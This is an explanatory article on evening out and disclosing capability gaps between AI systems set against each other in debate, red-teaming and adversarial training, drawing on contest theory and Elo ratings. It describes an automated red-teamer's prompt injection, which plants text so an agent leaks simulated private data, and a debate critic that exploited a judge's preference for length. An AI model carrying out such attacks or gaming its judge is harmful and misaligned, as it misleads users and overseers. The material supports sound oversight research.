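# Handicapping and disclosing the capability gap when AI systems are set against each other

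## How AI systems are set against each other, and what the overseer must decide

Adversarial oversight means checking or improving an AI system by giving it an opponent, usually another AI system. People use it when they cannot easily tell by inspection whether a system's answer is right or its behaviour safe. The opponent has an incentive to find the fault, so the person only has to recognise a fault that the opponent points out. In debate, two systems argue before a judge. In red-teaming, one system searches for another's failures. In adversarial training, developers use the results of such encounters to update both systems. The overseer is the person or organisation that sets up the encounter, fixes its rules and uses the result.

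The two systems are rarely equally strong, so the overseer must decide whether to even them up, by favouring one or holding the other back, and what to tell each of them about the gap. Economists have a well-developed theory of both decisions for people and firms competing for a prize. Applying that theory to AI requires some assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum.

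Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the line of argument the two sides chose to contest, not every argument for every destination. The scheme rests on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting.

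*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version in which a single Google DeepMind model plays both parts on competition-style mathematics problems. As generator it writes a solution, and as critic it argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, fixed during training, judges each problem by voting eight times. The generator's reward is its share of the votes and the critic gets the rest, so a 6–2 split in the generator's favour gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

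Here, "capability gap" means the gap between the two competitors. In a debate, the gap between the debaters and the judge also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is the structured search for a system's risks by people or AI, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains. OpenAI announced an automated red-teamer in *GPT‑Red* (2026), saying it built one because existing approaches did not scale and had become a bottleneck.

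*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mainly carries out prompt injection, planting text in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a file, so that the agent follows the planted instructions instead of its user's. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data, and one place to put its text. It can test drafts on the defending agent before submitting a final version. The overseer lets it alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, caps its trial queries, and uses automatic checks to reject attacks that break the rules. These limits are meant to make the attacks realistic, since a real attacker would face them too, but they also determine how strong the attacker is.

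The overseer wants to find failures so that developers can fix them, and has little interest in which system won. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than human red-teamers did.

### Adversarial training

GPT-Red serves as an example here as well, because OpenAI produced it by training attacker and defenders together. Each round of training runs as follows:

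1. The training program picks a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack.
2. The attacker experiments on the defender and submits an attack. An invalid attack earns nothing.
3. The defender carries on with its task from the point where the attack now sits.
4. The attacker earns a reward if it caused a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing its original task.
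5. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates both models.

The rewards are usually asymmetric, unlike those in a debate. The defender's reward also depends on how well it does the task, because a defender that refused to do anything would be safe from attack but useless. The attacker faces a varied population of defenders, so it learns to probe each one for its particular weaknesses instead of just learning the quirks of one.

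In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train the attacker alone, on single messages and then on longer conversations, before alternating updates between the attacker and the defender. A simpler method is to train the defender against an attacker that never changes, but in the experiments in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), this produced a less robust defender than training against an improving attacker did.

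### Why relative strength matters from the start

Irving and colleagues wrote that debate relies on the agents "being approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater could tell lies its opponent couldn't expose. Their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is about opponents of similar ability. Even if that claim is true in general, a liar with a large enough advantage could still convince the judge of a false answer.

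They make the two sides equal through self-play, in which the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), plays both sides. Self-play also provides a natural curriculum, because each side always faces an opponent about as good as itself, and its task gets harder as that opponent improves.

Two players with identical weights still differ in who speaks first. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two players argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, three chosen by each player. Both players used the same search procedure, but one had to defend a wrong digit. The honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. Irving and colleagues suggested three ways to offset an advantage from move order. The players could move simultaneously, or they could play two debates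 with the order swapped. One player could also get a head start, which is a fixed bonus added to its score regardless of its effort. The board game Go does this with komi, 6.5 extra points that the second player receives to make up for moving second.

The experience of Kenton and colleagues suggests that two systems with the same weights can still differ greatly in strength before a particular judge. Their generator and critic were the same model, but in early runs the critic's messages grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. They fixed this with a word limit on critiques, enforced by a penalty in proportion to the excess. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, though at 150 the critic could still occasionally dominate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error.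 A word limit is a resource limit, a cut in what a system may use, and here the overseer imposed it to set relative strength.

Self-play is also not always available. A company testing a model it is about to release must use that model as the defender and whatever attacker it has been able to build. If the attacker never succeeds, the overseer learns little and the attacker earns no reward to learn from. If the attacker always succeeds, every response by the defender earns the same reward, so the defender has nothing to learn from.

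Formal models of debate can obscure the capability gap between debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists what a designer controls: the question and the permitted answers, the language of the debate, the rules of argument, the stopping condition, the checks a judge can run and the debaters' incentives. The list omits relative strength, which the basic model doesn't need because both debaters see the whole state of the world and the analysis assumes that both play optimally. The paper mentions debaters with imperfect information as an extension.

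Existing setups differ a good deal in what each side knows about the other. Kenton and colleagues keep each player's reasoning private and show the opponent only the visible text. GPT-Red can query its defender and sometimes sees the defender's full record of actions after an attack. Irving and colleagues went furthest and suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier steps, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute. All of this is information about how a rival behaves or thinks. The economic theory covers a further choice, whether to tell a system how much stronger or weaker its rival is.

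### Contests

Economists call a competition a "contest" when each side spends effort it cannot get back for a chance of winning a prize. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) gives patent races and job promotions as examples. A firm that loses a patent race does not recover its research budget. The success function is the rule that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning.

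In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total score. If two equally skilled sides put in efforts of 0.3 and 0.2, their chances are 60% and 40%. In an all-pay auction the higher score always wins, so the same efforts give 100% and 0%, and the loser's effort is still used up. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) covers both types and a family of contests between them, which raise each side's effort to a power r before calculating the shares. At r = 1 this is the lottery contest. At r = 2 the side that put in 0.3 wins about 69% of the time, and as r grows the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

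The notation here follows Clark and Kundu (2021), in *Competitive balance*. The prize is worth 1. System 1 spends effort e1 and system 2 spends e2, and each unit of effort costs 1. The relative skill s says how much a unit of system 1's effort is worth compared with a unit of system 2's, so s = 4 means that system 1 gets four times as much out of the same effort. The handicap α is a multiplier that the overseer puts on system 1's score. System 1's score is then αs·e1, system 2's is e2, and

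**system 1's chance of winning = αs·e1 / (αs·e1 + e2).**

Each side tries to maximise its chance of winning minus its effort. Suppose s = 4 and both sides exert effort 0.16. Without a handicap (α = 1), system 1 wins 80% of the time and system 2 wins 20%, so after subtracting effort they average 0.64 and 0.04. Setting α = 1/4 makes the contest even. A value of α above 1 would favour system 1, which an overseer would want if system 1 were the weaker one. A head start would instead add a constant to one side's score.

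Clark and Kundu had people in mind, and their standard case is a newcomer competing with an incumbent, such as an outside candidate and an insider who want the same job. Only the newcomer knows s. The organiser wants as much total effort as possible. Before anything about s comes out, she commits to a handicap and a disclosure policy, which is a rule for whether each side will learn everything about the gap, nothing or a partial signal. In hiring, the firm can disclose information through an aptitude test and decide how much the test reveals. The nearest AI counterpart would be a new model facing an old one whose record everybody knows.

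For these systems, "effort" is most naturally read as computation, such as reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer), and "prize" as the reward for winning. The vote shares in the Google DeepMind debates add up to 1, as chances of winning do. The "cost of effort" has no such obvious counterpart. In those debates, a player's reward was the verdict minus penalties for bad formatting and for exceeding the word limit, with no penalty for thinking longer.

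### The contest-design argument

An uneven contest tends to draw little effort from either side, which is called the discouragement effect. The weaker side has little hope of winning and holds back, and the stronger side can then hold back too. By Clark and Kundu's formula for the case in which both sides know s, total effort is 0.32 when the gap is four to one and 0.50 when a handicap has cancelled the gap ("Handicaps and head starts" has the derivation). A contestant who learns that its rival is far ahead or far behind also has reason to change its effort, and the handicap affects whether it tries harder or eases off.

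The contest-design argument applies this reasoning to an overseer of AI systems:

1. The capability gap is one number, and the overseer can estimate it.
2. Each system chooses how much costly effort to spend.
3. Each system responds sensibly to what it is told about its rival.
4. What the overseer wants from the contest rises with the total effort of the two sides.

Therefore she should offset the gap with a handicap, and choose her disclosure policy to match.

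The overseer needs premise 1 to have a value of s from which to calculate α. Without premise 2, a handicap could only change who wins, because systems that spend the same effort whatever the odds won't try harder when the odds are evened. Disclosure also depends on premise 3, because information can't raise a system's effort unless it changes the system's behaviour. Premise 4 is needed to get from a prediction about effort to advice.

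The argument is valid enough that the dispute is over its premises, which the following sections test against experiments on AI systems. There are already some reasons to doubt them. The critic that overwhelmed its twin did so before a judge that favoured long answers, and a different judge might have produced a different gap. Premise 4 is an assumption about the overseer's aims, and Clark and Kundu note that an organiser may instead want a close contest, a large field or the best possible winner. An overseer who runs a debate wants a true verdict, and one who runs a red team wants failures she can fix, but more effort may or may not produce these results.

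## The capability gap and how it is measured

Premise 1 of the contest-design argument is that the capability gap is a single number the overseer can estimate. This is close to true if she fixes the two systems, the task, each side's role, the speaking order and the judge, and then runs many contests. It is much less true if she takes the number from a general leaderboard or from the same two systems doing something else.

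### Three different gaps

The number s measures the gap between the two contestants, but much of the research on debate varies the gap between the debaters and the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied the judge. The judges included people with no expertise in the topic and models as different as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.2. The debaters were equal however far the judge lagged behind them, and handicapping one of them would not have brought the judge closer to either.

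The two gaps can also differ within one debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes cases where the judge is weaker than both of the models advising it from cases where it is weaker than only the better one. In the second case, the judge may know more than the weaker model does.

In red-teaming, the attacker and the target do different jobs, so equal general ability doesn't imply an even contest. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measures the capability gap between them by comparing their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, and finds that attack success falls quickly once the target scores higher.

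### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the win rate. The system comes from chess. If A has rating E_A and B has rating E_B,

**A's chance of beating B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).**

If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and A's chance is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and equal ratings give 50%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. To fit the ratings, a researcher collects results between many pairs, usually counts a draw as half a win, and searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones. Statisticians call the underlying model the Bradley–Terry model.

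In a lottery contest where both sides spend the same effort and neither has a handicap, system 1 wins with probability s/(s + 1). Setting s = 10^(gap/400) turns this into the Elo formula. A gap of 400 points corresponds to s = 10, and the s = 4 of the earlier example corresponds to a gap of about 241 points. An overseer with reliable ratings could therefore calculate the handicap that evens the contest, α = 1/s.

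The conversion assumes that both systems spend equal effort. If s is 4 but the stronger system spends half as much effort as the weaker one, it wins 67% of the time, and the overseer would conclude that s is 2.

Ratings can work well for debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions in every pairing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each model argued both sides of each question. In the version where both debaters spoke at the same time, the ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula then gives a prediction for each pair, to set beside the win rate that Carro and colleagues (2025) observed:

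| Pair (higher-rated first) | Rating difference | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 199 | 76% | 80% |
| o3, GPT-4o | 146 | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 64% | 63% |
| o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 58% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 48 | 57% | 56% |

A single rating per model reproduces all six win rates to within about four percentage points. This is good evidence for premise 1, although the ratings come from those same six results.

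### From general capability to strength at a task

Running hundreds of debates to measure a gap is expensive, so an overseer might hope to use a general leaderboard instead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how general capability relates to strength at particular oversight games. In each game, one side tries to get past oversight and the other tries to stop it, and every model gets a separate Elo rating for each role. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

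Their model is a line with two flat ends. Write g for general capability and E for the rating in one role of one game:

- Below a threshold g1, E stays at a floor. The model isn't capable enough to play, as with a toddler at chess.
- Between g1 and g2, E rises in a straight line with slope m. If m is 0.5, then 100 extra points of general capability give 50 points at the game.
- Above g2, E stays at a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

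They fitted the model in two stages. First they computed the game ratings from the win rates of all pairs by minimising the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between predicted probabilities and results. Then they fitted four candidate curves to those ratings: a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both. They chose among these by the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises each extra parameter, so they included a plateau only where the data supported it.

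Their debate game sets the judge against the debaters, so the result concerns the gap between debater and judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general capability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The pattern was much the same on two other sets of questions. On a fourth, both ratings were mostly flat.

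Engels and colleagues then estimated how well debate would work for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the largest product. When the final system is 400 points of general capability above the first overseer, they estimate that debate has a 51.7% chance of success.

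Under the ordinary Elo formula, the weaker side of a 400-point gap would win only 9% of the time. The judge's 51.7% is much higher because a judge who picks at random is right half the time, so it is barely better than guessing. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range.

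The slope matters most to an overseer setting a handicap. Suppose two debaters' general ratings are 400 points apart, but the slope for arguing is zero. Then s is 1, and an overseer who trusted the leaderboard and set α = 1/10 would turn an even contest into one that the supposedly stronger system wins 9% of the time. How much general strength helps in debate seems to depend on the kind of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that ratings separated debaters much more on extractive tasks, where the answer lies in a text that the judge cannot see, than on closed tasks, which have no such text.

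### Where one number fails

**Roles and tasks.** Which of two systems is stronger can depend on the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran language models against one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of secret roles and deception. At chess, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1325 and GPT-5.2 had 933, which implies that Gemini would take about 90% of the points between them. At poker, GPT-5.2 won at least 57% of its matches against every opponent, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a handicap calculated from the chess ratings would have held back the weaker poker player.

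A model's performance can also depend on its role within a game. In Werewolf, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, who privately learns other players' roles and has to use that knowledge without attracting suspicion. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates models by puzzle duels, likewise separates solving hard puzzles from setting them. Oversight often assigns different roles too, such as attacker and defender, or solution writer and critic.

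The good fit in the table above hides a large variation. Carro and colleagues (2025) first asked each model every question five times, then asked again in different words. They kept only the questions on which every model stuck to its own answer after the rewording, and treated that answer as the model's belief, though they acknowledge that this is a weak way to measure belief. They then gave each model one rating for debates in which it argued for its belief and another for debates in which it argued against it.

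All four models won more when arguing for what they believed. In the debates where the two sides spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost identical ratings when defending their own beliefs, but o3 was about 100 points ahead overall because Claude's rating fell much further when it had to argue against its belief. The gap therefore ranges from close to nothing to well over 100 points depending on which side each model has to take, and no single handicap fits both cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) similarly found that, on questions with a known answer, debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct side.

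Another measure of strength gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one defending that model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5 usually preferred the opposing argument on relevance, clarity and evidence. So a model can win more debates on the side where its arguments seem weaker.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in the simultaneous debates, chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each argued. Much of the result therefore came from the question and the judge's own leanings. Letting each debater argue both sides cancels the unfairness of those leanings, but it doesn't make the judge more responsive to skill. If a judge ignored the arguments altogether, every debater would get the same rating. A small measured gap can therefore mean either that the debaters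 are similarly skilled or that the judge can't tell them apart.

**Speaking order.** When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6 points ahead of GPT-4o when they took turns but 53 points behind when they spoke simultaneously. To balance move order in chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each model play every opponent 20 times with white and 20 times with black. This works when moving first is worth about the same to every system, but it can't correct for one system being better suited to a format than another.

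Strength is non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that each wins 80% of its games against the one it beats, and that everyone plays everyone else equally often. All three then win half their games and get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for matchups that are really 80–20. If a second copy of A joins the pool, B loses more games and C wins more, so C's rating rises above B's, although B still beats C 80% of the time. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, in general, ratings depend on who plays whom when strength is non-transitive, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) discusses the distortion that near-copies cause.

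*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists cycles, which violate transitivity, among Go programs and in records of human chess. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions StarCraft II and Dota 2, but argues that real games are mostly transitive. Its main criticism is that Elo assumes differences in strength add up. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, Elo requires A to beat C 76% of the time, but in real games the rate may differ.

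Some apparent cycles are noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found about two cycles on average among their eight models in samples of 1,000 Werewolf games, but none in the full set of 31,472 games. Cycles matter less to an overseer who has only two systems and can play them against each other directly. They matter when she infers the gap from games against third parties, or when the systems keep changing during adversarial training.

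### Stand-ins for the gap

Experimenters often skip head-to-head contests and use something cheaper to say how far apart two systems are.

Benchmark scores are the most common measure of the capability gap. Carro and colleagues (2026) defend them as a broad measure that covers skills such as persuasion, but grant that it is limited. Their own data show one limit. Benchmarks rank GPT-5.2 below the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the study's questions correctly before seeing any debate, so the debaters had little room to improve its answers.

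Accuracy measured before the debate is closer to the task. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* builds it into the definition by assuming that accuracy always rises with capability. It is hard to choose which accuracy to measure. Elasky and colleagues recorded how often each model solved programming problems alone. Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65%. The larger gpt-oss model solved 68% and its smaller judge solved 59%. The two gaps are about the same, but debate helped only the Qwen judge, because only the Qwen critic was better than its judge at spotting wrong solutions.

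The third stand-in is withheld information. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a setup in which both debaters read a passage and the judge sees only the debate. This creates a gap between debaters and judge even if all three are the same model, and an experimenter can remove it by showing the judge the passage. But this is a gap in access rather than ability, since the judge could understand the passage if shown it. A judge overseeing a much more capable system might see all the relevant information and still not follow.

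None of the three gives s, the ratio of what two systems get from the same effort. A ten-point difference on a benchmark doesn't correspond to any fixed value of s, so an overseer who wants to know s has to learn it from contests between the systems.

### Why near-even contests measure best

Some contests are much more informative than others. Let θ be the natural logarithm of s, so that θ = 0 means an even match. The chance that system 1 wins is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and its slope, the rate at which p changes as θ changes, works out as p(1 − p). A single result is a win or a loss, and its variance is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, is the slope squared divided by the variance:

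**information in one game = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).**

This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the result becomes a foregone conclusion. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimated gap, follows from it:

| Win rate of the stronger side | Gap in Elo points | Information per game | Standard error after 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 35 points |
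| 76% | 200 | 0.18 | 41 points |
| 91% | 400 | 0.083 | 60 points |
| 99% | 800 | 0.010 | 175 points |

When the gap is 400 points, the overseer needs three times as many games to measure it with the same precision as in an even match. At 800 points, she needs about 25 times as many. If an attacker succeeds in all 100 of its attempts, the overseer can conclude that the gap is probably more than about 600 points, but she can't put an upper limit on it.

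*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) gives an example with four players whose skills, on the θ scale, are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The first two never play each other and both always beat the fourth, so only their games against the third show which of them is stronger. An overseer who can't play two systems against each other should therefore compare them through opponents of similar strength.

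Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues remark that closely matched models need more games than lopsided pairs, but they were concerned with ranking. A few games are enough to show which side of a 91–9 match is stronger. To set α, the overseer also needs to know the size of the gap.

She can also measure the gap by adjusting a handicap α until the two sides win equally often. If α multiplies the score, as the contest formula assumes, then s = 1/α. Games near an even win rate are the most informative. The word limit in the Google DeepMind debates also evened up the two sides, but it is not a multiplier, so it can't be converted into a value of s.

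## Handicaps and head starts

Once the overseer has estimated s, she must decide how to use it. If both systems know the gap and she runs a lottery contest, the handicap that draws the most effort is α = 1/s, which gives each side an even chance of winning. This result follows from a few lines of algebra, but it is harder to work out how far it applies to other contests and to AI systems.

### Why a gap lowers effort

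Write k for αs, the advantage that system 1 keeps after the handicap. System 1 chooses e1 to maximise its chance of winning minus its effort, k·e1/(k·e1 + e2) − e1. It should add effort until one more unit raises its chance by exactly what the unit costs, which is 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

**k·e2 / (k·e1 + e2)² = 1.**

System 2 maximises e2/(k·e1 + e2) − e2, and the same step gives

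**k·e1 / (k·e1 + e2)² = 1.**

The denominators are the same, so e1 and e2 must be equal. Putting e for both and solving gives

**each side's effort = αs/(1 + αs)², total effort = 2αs/(1 + αs)².**

Two equal systems each put in 0.25 of effort, for a total of 0.50. If s = 4 and there is no handicap, each puts in 4/25 = 0.16, the total is 0.32, and the stronger system wins 80% of the time. With a handicap of α = 1/4, the total returns to 0.50, the stronger system wins 50% of the time, and its average return after effort drops from 0.64 to 0.25.

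Both systems put in less effort than in the even match if system 1 becomes four times as productive. If system 1 kept its effort at 0.25, its score would be 1, and system 2 would win with probability e2/(1 + e2), which is always less than e2. Any effort by system 2 would exceed its expected gain, so system 2 would stop. But system 1 has no reason to keep its effort at 0.25 against a rival that has stopped. As system 1 reduces its effort, some effort becomes worthwhile for system 2 again, and the two settle at 0.16 each.

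Because system 1 wins with probability p = k/(1 + k), the effort formula simplifies to e = p(1 − p). This is also the formula for the information in one game, so the handicap that draws the most effort also gives the most informative results. Because both sides exert the same effort, the conversion from an Elo gap to s holds in this model.

The overseer doesn't need a very accurate estimate of s. After 100 games at a 400-point gap, the standard error is 60 points, which corresponds to an error in s of a factor of about 1.4. A handicap off by that much still draws a total of 0.485, out of a possible 0.50. Larger errors do more harm, and a handicap that is too strong does as much harm as one that is too weak. With s = 4, setting α = 1/16 gives a total of 0.32 again, but the stronger system now wins 20% of the time.

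### When the higher score always wins

In an all-pay auction no pair of fixed efforts is stable, because the side that is behind would either add just enough to get ahead or give up and save its effort. Each side therefore has to vary its effort unpredictably.

Suppose k is more than 1. System 2 never spends more than the prize is worth, so its score never exceeds 1. System 1 can make sure of winning by spending 1/k to score 1, which leaves it 1 − 1/k. It will vary its effort only if every level it uses gives the same expected return, which requires system 2 to spend y or less with probability 1 − 1/k + y/k. At y = 0, this means system 2 spends nothing with probability 1 − 1/k. System 1 spreads its score evenly between 0 and 1. Each side spends 1/(2k) on average, for a total of 1/k. Kirkegaard (2009), in *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, gives the same solution for contestants who differ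 in how much they value the prize.

With s = 4 and no handicap, the weaker system sits out 75% of the contests and wins 12.5% of them, and total effort averages 0.25. With a handicap of α = 1/4, total effort averages 1.00, the full value of the prize. The fair handicap is again 1/s, which here is the stronger system's effort per unit of score divided by the weaker system's.

| Gap s | Total effort, lottery contest | Total effort, all-pay auction | How often the weaker side spends nothing in the auction |
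|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | never |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 90% |

Without a handicap, the lottery contest draws more effort than the auction once s exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4, which is a gap of about 150 Elo points. *Discrimination in Contests*, by Mealem and Nitzan, reports the same threshold. An overseer who replaces a noisy judge with a precise one may therefore get less effort from badly matched systems, unless she also offsets the gap between them.

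### Head starts

A head start works very differently in the two kinds of contest. In the lottery contest, suppose that s = 4 and the weaker system gets a bonus of h on its score. Its effort e2 and the bonus affect either side's chances only through their sum, so it aims for the same sum as before, 0.16. With h = 0.1, it needs an effort of only 0.06. It still wins 20% of the time, and total effort falls from 0.32 to 0.22. Mealem and Nitzan describe the bonus as a perfect substitute for the contestant's own effort.

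If h is more than 0.16, the weaker system spends nothing and the stronger one competes against a fixed bar. Total spending is then at most 0.25, all of it from the stronger system. That maximum is higher than total spending without intervention when s is above about 5.8, but it is always lower than the 0.50 that a handicap produces.

Fu and Wu (2020) prove a more general version in *On the optimal design of biased contests*. In any lottery-type contest where a contestant has a head start, the overseer can replace the head start with a multiplier that gives that contestant the same final score once it puts in more effort. Its rivals face the same score as before, so they have no reason to change their effort. Everyone's chances stay the same and total effort rises. The proof covers any overseer who never loses from extra effort, whether or not she also cares who wins.

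In the all-pay auction the head start does much better. When s = 4 and the weaker system gets a bonus of 3, the stronger system has to exert at least 0.75 to win, and it varies its effort between 0.75 and 1. The weaker system still exerts no effort in 75% of contests. Total effort is 1.00, the same as with the fair handicap, but the stronger system supplies seven-eighths of it and still wins 87.5% of the time. If the overseer counts the work produced, 4·e1 + e2, the head start yields 3.6 and the handicap 2.5. Mealem and Nitzan's measure of effort corresponds to work produced, so they rank head starts above handicaps in all-pay auctions.

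Kirkegaard studies all-pay auctions in which each contestant's exact strength is private and the organiser knows only that one side tends to be stronger. Giving the weaker side a small head start always benefits the organiser, whatever handicap is already in force, but handicapping the stronger side may or may not.

This is because the plain auction, compared with the rule that would draw the most effort, lets the strong side win too often when both sides are having a poor day. It also lets the weak side win too often when both are at their best, because a weak contestant at its best overcompensates for its usual disadvantage. A head start for the weak side matters only when scores are low, so it corrects only the first problem. A handicap on the strong side moves every result towards the weak side, so it reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Kirkegaard finds that when the gap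 is large enough, it can be best to give the weak side a head start and also handicap it, though the two seem to work against each other.

In one of Kirkegaard's examples, the organiser should handicap only the weaker contestant, which is as strong as its rival when it wants the prize but sometimes has no interest in it. If it is interested 60% of the time, the best rule multiplies its score by 0.6. An AI attacker that matches the defender except when it refuses to attack would fit this description. Its overall win rate would make it look weak, but giving it a favourable multiplier on that evidence would be a mistake.

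Two milder instruments need less information. If the judge can call a tie, the overseer can commit in advance to awarding ties to the weaker side. Goel and Goyal (2023) show in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* that this raises both sides' effort. Ties are most likely in close contests, so extra effort from the weaker side makes a tie more likely, and extra effort from the stronger side makes one less likely. Under this rule, both sides therefore gain more from trying harder. In one formula Goel and Goyal study, a side's chance of an outright win is its score divided by the sum of its score and twice its rival's. With s = 4, total effort is 0.32 if a coin flip settles ties and 0.44 if the weaker side wins them all. The overseer has to know which side is weaker, but not by how much. The rule would suit a panel that casts eight votes, as the judge did in the Google DeepMind debates, because the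 votes can split 4–4.

When the systems meet in several separate battles, the organizer can also adjust how wins turn into prizes. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) find in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* that the best rule gives the weaker side a head start in wins, which may be zero, and awards the whole prize to the side with the higher total. The head start changes which battle decides the prize, and the best head start makes that battle as likely as possible to occur. Unlike a bonus on the score, it doesn't replace effort.

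An overseer who doesn't want to favour either side by name can award the whole prize for a win by a wide enough margin and split it otherwise. Fan and colleagues show that, with an odd number of battles, this neutral rule loses no effort as long as the weaker side's costs are at most about 7.4 times the stronger side's. Their results hold only if luck plays a large part in each battle, and the part it must play grows with the number of battles.

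### When an uneven contest is better

Even odds are best when the overseer wants the largest total effort from two contestants in a lottery contest. They may not be best if the overseer has a different goal, the number of contestants changes, or the contest is not a lottery.

Suppose she uses only the winner's work, for example by keeping the better of two solutions. Fu and Wu show that the stronger contestant should then win more often than the weaker one, because the same effort is worth more when the stronger one makes it. For s = 4, measuring work as before, the best handicap is about α = 0.41, and the stronger system wins 62% of the time. Setting α = 0.25 evens the odds but reduces the winner's expected work by about 7% compared with the best handicap.

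Fu and Wu also show that the case for equal odds is specific to contests between two. With three or more contestants, an overseer who wants to maximise total effort shouldn't let anyone win more than half the time, but she usually shouldn't equalise their chances either. If effort only weakly influences the result, the best rule can even favour the strongest contestants, because favouring the weak does little to make them try harder and the strong still can't win easily.

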